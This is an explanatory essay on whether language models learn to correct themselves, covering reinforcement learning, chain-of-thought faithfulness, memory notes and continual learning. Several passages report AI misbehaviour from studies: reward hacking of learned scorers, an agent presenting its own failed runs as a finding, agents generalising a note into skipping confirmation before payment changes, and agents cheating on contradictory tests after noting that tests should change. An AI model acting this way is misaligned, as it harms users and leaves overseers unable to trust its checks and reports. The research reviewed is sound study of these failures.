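A frontier model can miss its own mistake even when the evidence is in its results. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an example from the October round of the staff tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other language models. It set the limit on the length of their replies too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return any answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

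The error was in the design, where Li suspects that stronger models tend to go wrong. The arithmetic may well have been fine, so rechecking it would not have caught the error. This single case doesn't show how often such errors go undetected. People make them too. Apple's researchers missed the impossible river puzzles in their own study until outside readers pointed them out.

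## Does rewarding right answers teach a model to correct itself?

In Self-Correction Bench, reasoning models showed little or no blind spot for errors in their own replies. Developers train these models largely by reinforcement learning.

This changes what premise 1 means. A model that has only been pretrained has learned everything from text that others wrote. Reinforcement learning also trains it on the results of its own attempts. The model is still fitting statistical dependences, but some of them now connect what it did with what happened next. Pearl's hierarchy places this kind of information one level above observation.

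### Eight attempts at one question

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero. They started from a pretrained model and gave it no worked examples of reasoning to copy. Training repeated these steps:

1. The model writes several attempts at the same question, each with its working and a final answer.
2. A program scores each attempt. It compares a maths answer with the known one, or runs a piece of code against tests. There is also a small formatting requirement, that the working and the answer appear in the right places.
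3. The training software subtracts the group's average score from each score.
4. It divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. The result is called the advantage.
5. It adjusts the weights to make attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative one less probable. A cap limits how much any one update can gain this way, and a penalty discourages the model from drifting far from an earlier version of itself.

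Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are right, so two score 1 and six score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Then:

advantage of a right attempt = (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73

advantage of a wrong attempt = (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58

If seven of the eight answers were right, each right answer would get an advantage of only +0.38 and the wrong one would get −2.65. If all eight were right, or all wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question. Training therefore needs questions that the model answers correctly sometimes but not always. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), which compares this kind of training across several pretrained models, reports that training fails when the questions don't match the model's current ability.

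DeepSeek used 16 attempts per question and 32 questions per step. Over 10,400 steps, that comes to about 5.3 million attempts.

### How the score reaches the checking

The score depends only on the final answer, but every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, including a "Wait" in the middle of the reasoning.

Suppose that two of the eight attempts include a recheck. One of those two is right, compared with only one of the other six. The attempts with a recheck have an average advantage of about +0.58, and the rest average −0.19. Training will therefore make rechecking more probable on balance, although no one told the model what a recheck is. Backtracking can become more common in the same way.

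The recheck might have had nothing to do with the success, since the model could have written "Wait" in an attempt that was already going well. Over many attempts, this kind of luck cancels out. Consider a single point in the working, where the model writes "Wait" with probability p and otherwise carries on. If q₁ is its chance of ending up right after "Wait" and q₀ its chance after carrying on, the average push on the log-odds of "Wait", before dividing by the standard deviation, is:

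p(1 − p)(q₁ − q₀)

A promising start raises q₁ and q₀ equally, so it doesn't affect q₁ − q₀. Because the model chooses at random whether to recheck at that point, training works like a randomised trial of rechecking there.

The formula also implies that reinforcement learning can strengthen a useful habit that the model sometimes tries, but has great difficulty starting one that the model never tries. With p at 10% and a 20-point difference in success, the push is 0.018. With p at one in 10,000, it is 900 times weaker, and with p at zero, it is zero.

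### Why copying corrections failed

It might seem simpler to show a model examples of corrected answers and train it to imitate them. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, tried this at Google DeepMind before developing their own method, SCoRe. They used Gemini 1.5 Flash, now long out of date, on competition-style maths problems. The model answered, then received a prompt saying that there might be an error, and answered again. The figures are percentages of all problems:

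| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Imitating the model's own successful corrections | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| Imitating right answers placed after wrong ones | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

Imitation failed for two reasons. First, the examples contained the old model's mistakes, and the trained model made different ones. During training, it got better at correcting a fixed set of wrong answers but worse at correcting its own. Second, models learned not to change their answers. When the researchers added examples in which both answers were right, one model stopped changing right answers to wrong ones, but it also stopped correcting wrong ones.

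Ordinary reinforcement learning on two attempts fixed the first problem but not the second. Giving the best possible first answer and then repeating it earns as much reward on the training questions as correcting a mistake, and is easier to learn.

SCoRe's two stages make that shortcut less attractive. In the first stage, only the second answer earns a reward, and a penalty keeps the first answer close to what the untrained model would have written. The model can't do better by improving its first answer, so it has to learn to change wrong ones. In the second stage, both answers earn rewards, and the second also gets a bonus:

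reward for second answer = r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 if the first and second answers are right and 0 if they are wrong, and α sets the size of the bonus. If α is 2, correcting a wrong answer scores 3, keeping a right answer scores 1, and spoiling a right answer scores −2. In principle, this could teach a model to get the first answer wrong on purpose, but there is no sign that it did, because first answers improved too.

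Kumar and colleagues report that training improved self-correction by 15.6 points. Before training, a second attempt lowered the model's accuracy by 11.2 points; afterwards, it raised accuracy by 4.4 points. Most of the improvement came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The model did this to about 2% of its right answers after training, down from 30%, and it corrected 14.5% of its wrong answers, up from about 10%. At these new rates, a second attempt would raise accuracy for any model whose first attempts are right less than about 86% of the time, compared with 24% at the old rates.

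Correcting solutions also helped more than writing extra ones. With a budget of 32 solutions per problem, majority voting raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while writing 16 solutions, correcting each one once and then voting raised it by 10.5 points.

Rewarding only single answers raised the model's first-attempt accuracy to 61.8%, but accuracy fell to 59.4% when the model was asked for a second attempt. The model had become better at answering but had not learned to review its answers on request, and it needed a reward for reviewing to learn that.

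### DeepSeek's "aha moment"

R1-Zero could revise its reasoning before giving a final answer, though it had no separate second attempt. During training, its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew much longer. Partway through one algebra problem, it wrote "That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back to the original equation.

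Guo and colleagues counted ten words that suggest second thoughts, such as "wait", "mistake" and "check". The count rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. They take this as evidence that the model developed new strategies by itself.

Some of the increase may only reflect longer responses. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that R1-Zero's responses to 500 maths questions were about eight times as long as the pretrained model's. If DeepSeek's count was per response, a five- to sevenfold rise would mean the words as a group had become no more common relative to the length of the text. DeepSeek also doubled the maximum length of a response at step 8,200, around the time the use of "wait" spiked.

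Longer responses aren't necessarily more careful. Liu and colleagues point out that the standard version of the training method divides each attempt's effect on the model by its length. A wrong attempt of 10,000 tokens therefore gets a tenth of the penalty per token of one with 1,000 tokens, so training favours long wrong answers over short ones. The method also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards for each question, which they object to because it gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. Removing both divisions stopped wrong answers from getting steadily longer and didn't reduce accuracy.

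### Where the second thoughts came from

Liu and colleagues ran the pretrained model that DeepSeek had started from and found that it already sometimes reconsidered its work. In one solution it wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." A likely source is the pretraining data. DeepSeek reports that the web pages in it included many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that the maths and code contained a lot of written reasoning.

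Self-correction can develop without a sudden jump. *Logic-RL* (2025) trained a model on logic puzzles and found signs of reflection and verification by step 10. The model then gradually used words such as "check" and "verify" more often.

The most thorough investigation, *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026), traced the word "wait" through the training histories of openly available models. It examined 18 cases in which developers applied reinforcement learning to a pretrained model that hardly ever used the word. Accuracy on a maths test rose by a median of 42.9 points, but in 17 of the 18 cases the word stayed below 0.05 uses per 1,000 tokens. One model's accuracy rose from 10.8% to 91.4% while it wrote "wait" four times in nearly 2.4 million tokens. No other phrase, such as "hold on" or "let me check", took its place.

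The word "wait" usually came from training data. Of 14 models that started without it and then trained on examples of written reasoning, 13 adopted it. OLMo-3 picked it up during a late stage of pretraining that included such examples, and reinforcement learning then more than doubled its frequency. We would expect this from the formula above, since training can't reinforce a word the model never writes. But the reward doesn't always favour the word. Kou and colleagues taught a small model to write "wait" about 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens, then applied their own version of reinforcement learning. The word disappeared, while accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%.

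So a model can improve greatly without visibly reconsidering its answers, although part of the improvement comes from learning to respond in the expected format. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model that averaged 51.4% on five maths tests. Before training, it averaged 38.2% when given only the question, but 0.0% when they wrapped the question in DeepSeek's standard instructions. The gain is about 13 points over the first score and 51 over the second.

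*SimpleRL-Zoo* offers evidence that training does more than select among answers a model would have given anyway. In its experiments, training raised the chance of getting at least one right answer in a set number of attempts by 10 to 30 percentage points. This doesn't prove that the model gained a new ability, because the chance also rises when a model gets more reliable at problems it could already solve. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has about an 8% chance of solving it at least once in eight. If training raises its success rate to 20%, that chance rises to 83%.

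Reinforcement learning can still make an inherited habit more useful. Kou and colleagues gave OLMo-3 partly finished solutions, some with an arithmetic error inserted, and checked whether "wait" appeared in the next two sentences the model wrote. Before reinforcement learning, "wait" appeared after 47.1% of the errors, and afterwards 73.7%. False alarms, where "wait" appeared although no error had been inserted, rose less, from 19.9% to 25.4%. The trained model had become better at noticing errors in its own working, which should go unnoticed according to premise 4.

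Even so, if one step in ten contained an error, only about a quarter of the trained model's "waits" would follow an error. The study also tested only models of up to 32 billion parameters, and it tracked the word "wait", which a model can write without reconsidering anything.

### Teaching correction one step at a time

Training can also reward correction at the step where the error occurs. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) does this in two stages. In the first, the model sees the correct start of a solution and learns to prefer a right next step to a wrong one. In the second, the model sees a solution that already includes the wrong step and learns to prefer a continuation that flags and fixes the error over one that builds on it.

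The second stage used only 8,416 examples, and the gains were small. Accuracy on competition-style maths problems rose from 55.7% to 58.6% for the older Qwen2-7B-Instruct, but only from 72.9% to 73.5% for the newer Qwen3-8B. The researchers suggest that newer models already correct themselves more often, so there is less to teach them.

They call the method reinforcement learning, but the model learns from a fixed set of comparisons instead of its own new attempts. The method may therefore have the same problem that Kumar and colleagues found with imitation, where a model learns to fix mistakes unlike the ones it makes.

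### Does the written checking do any work?

A model might write "Wait, let me check" and then give the answer it would have given anyway. Liu and colleagues compared R1-Zero's responses to the same question with and without signs of reflection. For nearly half of the questions, the responses with reflection were no more accurate. Reflection could still help, because a model may reconsider mostly when an attempt is going badly, much as the doctors in the earlier example gave the drug mostly to severe cases. Researchers have to change the checking itself to find out what it does.

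Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, did so in training. This is the study from Subbarao Kambhampati's group in which incorrect reasoning did no harm. They trained small networks from scratch to find paths through mazes. Some networks learned from paths alone. Others also learned to write out a search first, listing the squares that a standard algorithm would explore. For a third group, the researchers swapped the searches around, so that each maze came with the search for a different one. The networks solved these shares of new mazes:

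| Working in the training examples | After training on examples | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | – |
| Correct search | 79.9% | 89.6% |
| Search from another maze | 83.3% | 99.5% |

The networks trained on swapped searches never wrote a valid search, yet they did at least as well as those trained on correct ones. The working therefore can't have helped by describing how to solve the maze. But networks that wrote no working did far worse, so writing something helped a lot. The researchers didn't replace a network's working while it was answering, so the experiment doesn't show that the answer is unaffected by what the network has written.

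Reinforcement learning rewarded only the paths, not the searches. In a network trained on a different kind of maze, it raised the success rate from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of right answers with valid working fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. So rewarding right answers can make the written reasoning less reliable. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that he doubts this training gives models an incentive to describe their reasoning faithfully.

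The experiment with strings of dots suggests that meaningless text can help because each extra token gives the network another place to compute before it has to answer. But a dot is the same whatever the network has just worked out, so it can't record a result the way words and numbers can. A calculation with many steps in sequence may need each result written down so that the next step can start from it.

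The estimate that 30% to 60% of steps have minimal effect comes from Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*. To test a step, they slightly changed the numbers in it, asked the model to answer immediately, and measured how much its confidence in its original final answer changed. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too. A step's score is the average size of the two effects. For example, if changing a step makes no difference when the earlier steps are intact but lowers confidence from 50% to 20% when they aren't, its score is (0 + 0.30)/2 = 0.15.

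A step counted as decorative if it scored 0.005 or less. On a set of maths problems, nearly 60% of the steps in Qwen3.6-35B's working were decorative, compared with about 35% in Kimi-K2.6's and almost 30% in Nemotron3-Super-120B's. The test may undercount useful steps because the model has to answer straight away, and a step that opens up a new approach might matter only several steps later. A check that finds nothing wrong may also have little effect, even if it would matter when there was an error. Changing the earlier numbers partly fixes this by giving the check something to catch. Sometimes the model followed a correct check and recovered the right answer, and sometimes it ignored the check.

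Other steps clearly do matter. Removing the lowest-scoring half of Nemotron3-Super-120B's steps barely affected its accuracy, but removing the highest-scoring ones quickly lowered it. Training a smaller Nemotron model on shortened reasoning reduced its average working from 732 tokens to 488 with no loss of accuracy. (The paper describes this as a 66% reduction, but 67% is what was left.)

Limiting the length of a model's responses can also show whether it needs its working. Liu and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with a limit of 3,000 tokens and then 8,000. Its average score on five maths tests rose from 28.5% to 54.7% with no change to its weights. Some of that gain must come from responses that had reached the 3,000-token limit before stating an answer. But the model couldn't skip to its answer under the lower limit, as it could have if it hadn't needed the working.

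More reasoning doesn't improve performance on every task. *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (2026) tested OpenAI's o3 on counting tasks at different levels of reasoning effort. As effort increased, accuracy hardly changed, and the gap between the model's results on different kinds of items tended to widen.

The evidence suggests that a long chain of thought usually contains some steps that the answer depends on and many that it doesn't, and that reading the chain is not a reliable way to tell them apart. A user who sees a model check its work therefore can't assume that the check affected the answer.

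### Tasks without a clear score

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what a writer put next, even when the writer was wrong. Reinforcement learning adds a reward for getting the answer right, which favours using the checking habits the model learned from text. Premise 4 leaves out this second reward. Training can make the check better at finding errors even if the same weights produce both the error and the check.

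The benefit depends on having a score that the model can't easily exploit. For maths and code, DeepSeek avoided scoring answers with another neural network, because a model can learn to exploit the scorer's weaknesses, which is called reward hacking. For general helpfulness it had no fixed rule, so it trained a scoring network on 66,000 pairs of answers that another language model had compared. It used this network's scores only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it had found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

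R1, which DeepSeek released after adding these further stages, scored much higher on writing tests graded by a language model. Such tests measure which answer the grading model picks, and it may pick one that is confident but wrong.

The gains were also uneven across questions that do have right answers. On the 2024 mathematics exam, where rechecking can expose a mistake in algebra, R1 scored 79.8%, about double the 39.2% scored by DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model. Rechecking can't supply a fact the model never learned, and R1's results on two tests of obscure facts were mixed. It scored 30.1% on one, compared with V3's 24.9%, but on a Chinese test of the same type it scored 63.7%, below V3's 68.0%.

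## Do models learn lasting lessons from their mistakes?

Reinforcement learning normally ends before release, and the weights then stay fixed. If a user corrects the model on Monday, it can make the same mistake on Tuesday unless something outside the weights has stored the correction. This is the objection in premise 5.

Suppose a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run programs, is working on a project called Heron, which writes dates with the day first. The agent reads 03/04/2026 as 4 March instead of 3 April, so customers get payment reminders a month early, and the user points out the mistake. The correction could end up in the current conversation, a note for later conversations, the model's weights, or the training data for the developer's next model.

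### Using a correction straight away

A correction becomes part of the text that the model continues, so it can influence everything the model writes later in the conversation, including code for other files. It is lost when the conversation ends, and may be lost sooner in a very long conversation because some software shortens the history to make room.

A correction can give the model information that it couldn't find by checking its own work. If no file in Heron states the date format, rereading the code won't reveal it. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compares how well models improve flawed responses with and without a user's comment on what was wrong. On 1,000 naturalistic examples, a large model fixed the problem 70% of the time without the comment and 89% with it. A smaller model went from 26% to 53%, so it still failed almost half the time with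 the comment.

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how much good feedback could improve models' answers. GPT-4.1 mini, given the correct answers and any available worked solutions, told other models where they had gone wrong, without revealing the answer. Those models could then try again, up to ten times. Their scores rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. On a hard mathematics exam, even the best models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, stayed 15–25% below the score they would have reached by acting on all the good feedback.

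On multiple-choice questions, models often kept choosing the same one or two options after being told they were wrong. With four options, a model that ruled out each wrong answer would reach the right one by the fourth attempt. Jiang and colleagues tested whether overconfidence or unfamiliar subject matter explained this resistance to feedback, and neither did.

Some of that feedback was vague or mistaken because a language model wrote it. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) removed this problem by using requirements that a program could check, such as an exact word count and the inclusion of certain phrases. After each draft, the program listed every requirement the draft still didn't meet, including how many words to add or cut. Each model had eight revisions.

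Average success across three kinds of task, counting first drafts that needed no revision, ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Model size predicted success poorly. For example, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 75.8%, slightly above the 70-billion version. Large gaps remained when different models revised the same drafts, so the weaker models weren't failing only because their first drafts were worse.

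Some models hardly responded to the feedback. One Qwen3 model's median change in length was zero for requests ranging from cutting ten words to adding twenty. Between 79% and 90% of failed runs, depending on the task, also repeated an earlier draft exactly. Sutskever's example of a model that alternates between two bugs is the same kind of failure.

The old drafts were part of the cause of the repetition. Jiang and colleagues took runs that had begun to repeat themselves and deleted the earlier drafts and comments, leaving only the latest. Llama 3.1 8B then escaped the repetition at its next step more often, by 42 percentage points, but its final success rate rose by only 11 points. Even after escaping, it usually failed to meet all the requirements.

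So the best models of 2026 can almost always act on a correction that spells out what is wrong, when a program can check the result. But "add twelve words" leaves a model much less to work out than "the dates are wrong". Nobody seems to have repeated the feedback-friction experiments, which used harder problems, on these newer models.

### Keeping notes on past failures

The agent could also write "Heron: dates are day first" in a file that software loads at the start of each conversation.

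In 2023, Noah Shinn and colleagues introduced Reflexion, an influential early version of this idea. After a failed attempt, the model wrote a short reflection on what had gone wrong, stored it, and read it before trying again. Zhou (2026) writes in *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* that this worked well when something outside the model gave a clear signal, as tests do for code. Reflexion mainly helped the model retry the same task, so its reflections were closer to hints than to lasting lessons.

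A wrong diagnosis can prevent a model from correcting its mistake. Zhou gave Qwen3-8B 100 difficult questions and made it classify each failure under one of five headings. It classified 96 of its 100 first failures as formatting errors, and in 58 cases it made the same formatting error in every attempt. Accuracy was 38%, compared with 50% when the model could write its reflections freely.

Reflection without an outside signal can be worse than no reflection. In *Beyond Output Critique*, Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared their own method with Reflexion, with models judging their own answers to puzzles and maths problems. A single round of Reflexion lowered DeepSeek-R1's average score from 69% to 55%, mostly because the model abandoned right answers. Intrinsic self-correction can do the same harm, and storing the mistaken reflection would make that harm last.

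More recent tests measure whether experience with one task helps with the next. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) includes a test that closely resembles the Heron problem. An agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database that lists electronics prices in cents and other prices in dollars. An agent that learns this early can answer later questions with fewer searches. Halfway through, the database changes, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

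They ran each system twice, once with its earlier experience and once starting afresh on every question, and measured:

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system's gain is the share of the possible improvement it achieves through experience, so raising its score from 40 to 55 out of 100 is a gain of 15/60, or 25%. The best system in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the full history of its earlier work in its context, had an average gain of 25.4% over six kinds of task. That may understate how well it learned, because nobody has shown that the maximum score is achievable. On some tasks it learned almost nothing. Systems also often kept early, incorrect beliefs after feedback had contradicted them.

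When Sonnet 4.6 had to rely on its own notes, its gain fell to 18.2%. Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the history works better than purpose-built memory systems. But GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% with the full history and 20.2% with a memory system called Mem0, so the comparison is closer than that conclusion suggests. A full history eventually becomes too long for a model to read, so an agent that works on Heron for years will need a way to select from it.

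### When a lesson doesn't fit

Notes can also make an agent fail at something it could otherwise do. In *MemDev-Bench*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had an agent work through earlier tasks from a real software project, then attempt a later one from the same project with or without a memory of that work. The agent was Anthropic's Claude Code, running on the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

On 133 tasks that the agent usually failed, the best memory system raised its success rate from 35.3% to 42.6%. It gained 12.1 points from tasks that the agent solved only with memory and lost 4.8 from tasks that it solved only without memory. On 50 tasks that the agent usually solved, memory had little room to help. When the history included unrelated work, the average success rate was 93.5% with memory and 94.0% without. That difference is too small to mean much, but it is consistent with self-review, where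 a more reliable model has more correct answers that it could change to wrong ones.

Chen and colleagues traced 115 failures to items in the agent's memory. Most often, the agent had applied an old solution to the wrong part of the program. Our agent would make a similar mistake if it applied the Heron correction to a file from an American supplier, whose dates put the month first.

Part of the problem is how models write their notes. In experiments from *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026), users told an agent during minor clean-up jobs that it didn't need to keep asking for confirmation. The agents wrote notes using Anthropic's memory tool. Depending on the model, 69% to 94% of the notes turned the remark into a standing rule. One note read that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions".

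The researchers then gave the agents simulated tasks with much higher stakes, such as changes to payments. Claude Sonnet 4.6 skipped a necessary check before acting in 66–81% of runs when it had notes, depending on the type of task, but almost never did so without them. Giving the models the original conversation instead of a note usually did less harm, but Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 still acted unsafely in 10–60% of runs. Better notes would therefore solve only part of the problem, because models also apply lessons too broadly.

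In another experiment, Liang and colleagues had agents repair outdated tests for code that was correct. Many of the agents wrote in their notes that when a test and the code disagree, the test should change. The researchers then gave them programming tasks whose tests contradicted the specification, so they could pass only by cheating. Opus 4.8 cheated in 29% of tasks without the notes and 74% with them, while Claude Fable 5's rate hardly changed.

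Critics who hold premise 3 expect models to generalise too little, but here the models generalised too much. Models do sometimes generalise too little. *EmbodiedMemory-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on simulated household tasks, describes GPT-5.4-mini seeing corrections that put a key chain and a credit card in the same place, then failing to infer that a watch belonged there too. An agent has to judge how widely each lesson applies, and a note that records the circumstances ("Heron's own files, not suppliers' files") makes that easier.

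Sometimes the software never saves the lesson. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes a deployment in which one part of the program never called the function that wrote memories. The memory store stayed empty and no error message appeared, so a user who had corrected the agent would have had no sign that the correction was lost.

### Why weights are hard to correct

Fine-tuning the model on the correction would make it last without a note. But the model uses the same weights for many skills, so a change that improves one can damage another, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

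A model with two weights can show how learning a new skill can erase an old one. Suppose one skill needs w₁ + w₂ to equal 2, and another needs w₁ to equal 3. With both weights at 1, the model has the first skill. Training only on the second raises w₁ to 3 but leaves w₂ at 1, because the second skill doesn't depend on w₂. The sum is then 4, so the model loses the first skill. Lowering w₂ to −1 would have given the model both skills, and training would have moved w₂ towards that value if it had included examples of the first skill. This is why developers often include old material in new training.

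*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight ways of updating the model Qwen3-8B as it moved from using tools to answering financial questions and then to biology. One method, GEPA, rewrote the model's instructions without changing its weights. It raised the finance score by almost 40%, but nearly all of that improvement disappeared when the method went on to biology. So old lessons can also be lost from instructions if each rewrite is based only on the latest task.

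The method that preserved skills best, SDFT, trained the model's weights on new examples while keeping its predictions close to its earlier ones. It was the only method whose three scores all ended at or above their starting values. However, methods of this kind had trouble replacing facts that had changed, because keeping a model close to its old predictions preserves its mistakes as well as its skills. Reinforcement learning replaced outdated facts more successfully but was easily disrupted by unreliable rewards.

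Even when a new fact gets into the weights, the model may not be able to use it flexibly. After fine-tuning on "Heron writes dates day first", a model may complete that sentence correctly but fail to answer "Which project writes dates day first?" Lukas Berglund and colleagues named this the reversal curse in 2023. They fine-tuned models on invented facts of the form "A is B" and found that the models couldn't supply A when given B. GPT-4 had a similar problem with facts about real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time.

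The next-token loss helps to explain this. Training on the Heron sentence raises the probability of "day first" after "Heron". It doesn't directly raise the probability of "Heron" after a question about day-first dates, because training never required that prediction. A coherent set of beliefs would link the two probabilities, but nothing in the training forces the weights to do so. The same models had no such difficulty when the sentence was in the current conversation, where they could look back at both halves of it.

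In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), Andrew Lampinen and colleagues gave models the same invented facts either in the prompt or through fine-tuning, then tested them on reversals and simple deductions. Models generally drew more of these inferences when the facts were in the prompt, but fine-tuned models could manage some reversals when the facts belonged to a larger body of connected knowledge.

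They also found a partial remedy, which was to put the facts in a model's prompt, have it draw inferences from them, and add those inferences to the fine-tuning data. For Heron, that would mean training on both the correction and its consequences: 03/04 is in April, 25/12 is a valid date, and Heron is one of the projects with day-first dates.

A small model can now learn from use without obvious damage to its other abilities, at least in simulation. Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, gave two models of under 10 billion parameters long sequences of office and AI research tasks. A simulated user gave each finished task one score and one comment. The model then did the following:

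1. It repeated the task seven times in a saved copy of the original files, so that nothing happened to the user's own work.
2. A frozen copy of the original model turned the user's feedback into a checklist and graded the new attempts with it.
3. Training adjusted the weights towards the attempts with higher grades, much as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero.

On new research tasks, Google's Gemma 4 model improved its score from 21.3 to 41.2, while the better of two methods that kept notes or examples reached 26.9. On new office tasks, its score rose from 40.2 to 46.8, only slightly above the 45.6 reached by the better of those two methods. After the office training, it still averaged 52.9 on seven tests of general ability.

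This is the strongest evidence that a single deployed system can turn users' corrections into lasting skill. But the model had feedback on 1,800 research tasks or 2,000 office tasks. A real user might mention the date format once and expect the agent to remember it, and the experiment doesn't show that one comment is enough.

### Who does the learning?

By late 2026, the leading laboratories had mostly adopted the first two routes in their products. Anthropic offers the memory tool that Liang and colleagues tested, and both Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can continue a long conversation by compressing its earlier parts. No leading laboratory appears to have announced a general chatbot that retrains its weights on each user's corrections. One obstacle is that many users share the same weights. Heron's users want day-first dates and others want the month first, so the laboratory would have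 to keep separate weights for each customer or train one model to tell the cases apart. The small models in Tan and colleagues' study avoid this problem because each user can run their own copy.

Finally, the Heron correction may reach later models through the developer. If the developer can use the conversation, it may turn it into a training example, or build programming tasks with ambiguous dates and reward the next model for checking the project's convention. That model may then avoid this type of error for everyone, but it probably won't know anything about Heron and may arrive months later. The developer may also never notice the correction, or may fix the problem and cause another elsewhere.

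Developers do learn lasting lessons from their models' mistakes. GPT-4 often failed puzzles that used scrambled alphabets, and GPT-5.4 solves almost all of them. Published failures may have prompted some of that improvement, although outsiders can't tell which changes in training were responsible. When developers respond to a failure this way, they change how later models are trained, and the model that failed stays the same.

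Premise 5 is about whether an individual system learns from its mistakes. It is right about a released model's weights but wrong if "model" means the whole product, because an agent that keeps notes can do better on its next task, though the improvement is smaller than one might hope and the agent may misapply the lesson. The premise doesn't cover what developers learn from one model to the next, so it doesn't show that the same failures will recur in every future model, and the record is evidence against that claim.

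Sutskever thinks the individual kind matters most. He told Patel that people know relatively little when they start a job and "rely on continual learning". He imagines releasing a system like a very bright 15-year-old, which would then learn to be a programmer or a doctor by doing the work. Patel added that copies of such a system could learn different jobs and pool what they had learned, which people cannot do. Pooling would let one user's correction help everybody, but it could also spread a wrong lesson to every copy, such as never to ask for confirmation.

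## When should anyone rely on a model's answer?

Even if all five premises of the case against language models were true, a model's answer could still merit the trust we give people, because we can check some answers without knowing how the model produced them. If a model gives 89 × 97 as the factorisation of 8,633, anyone with a calculator can confirm it, whether the model worked out the factors, had memorised them or guessed.

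People trust answers for three main reasons. The answer may come from a reliable method, such as the one a pharmacist uses to work out a dose. The source may have a good record on similar questions. Or somebody may have checked the answer, as with the multiplication. Premises 1, 2, 4 and 5 are about how a model works, and premise 3 is about its record on unfamiliar cases. None is about outside checks, so at most they could justify distrusting unchecked answers.

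### Right answers and right reasons

Melanie Mitchell wants models to be right for the right reasons. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that it is more productive to talk about what models can do than to discount their successes because of how they achieve them. Mitchell partly agrees, and gives the example of AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting protein structures, which relies on complex statistical associations that nobody has spelled out but that seem to work.

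Bubeck is right when someone can check each answer, or when new cases resemble old ones whose outcomes are known, and Mitchell is right otherwise. For example, a model that sorts an insurer's post into urgent and routine might learn that urgent letters mention a solicitor. As long as that pattern holds, it doesn't matter how the model sorts the letters. But if the insurer's biggest client starts printing its solicitor's name on every letter, the model will mark that client's routine letters as urgent, and only someone who knew that it relied on mentions of a solicitor could have predicted the error.

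Ordinary users have little access to those reasons, because the reasoning a model writes out may not match the computation that produced its answer. For most people, then, the process is more often a reason for caution than for confidence, and they have to rely on the model's track record and on checks of its answers.

### What a proof checker settles

The strongest check available is a machine-checked proof. If a program such as Lean accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, however the model found the argument. thezvi reports that Henry Yuen, who had spent years on one of the problems that OpenAI's model solved in August, presumed the proof was correct because there was said to be a Lean version. Yuen hadn't yet digested the argument and still wanted to know why anyone would have thought of that approach, but the theorem can be true without an answer to that question.

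thezvi also warns that a Lean proof may not prove what it is said to prove. Somebody has to translate the claim into formal language, and a mistake there can produce a valid proof of a different claim. In Lean, for example, subtraction on the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. If someone used these numbers to express "this company never makes a loss" as "revenue minus costs is at least zero", Lean would accept a proof for any company, including one that loses money.

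A person still has to read the formal statement and its definitions, and confirm that the proof adds no assumptions. This is usually far less work than reading the proof.

Few everyday questions have a checker like this. Communications of the ACM notes that such tools must be tuned for each application and are a poor fit for chatbots. Software tests do a similar job for programs but are weaker, because they cover only the inputs somebody thought to try.

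### When a good record misleads

Without a check, most people fall back on the track record. But a record is a fact about a model and a set of cases together, and it can mislead when the cases change. If a model is right on 95% of familiar cases and 60% of unfamiliar ones, and f is the share of familiar cases, then:

accuracy = f × 95% + (1 − f) × 60%

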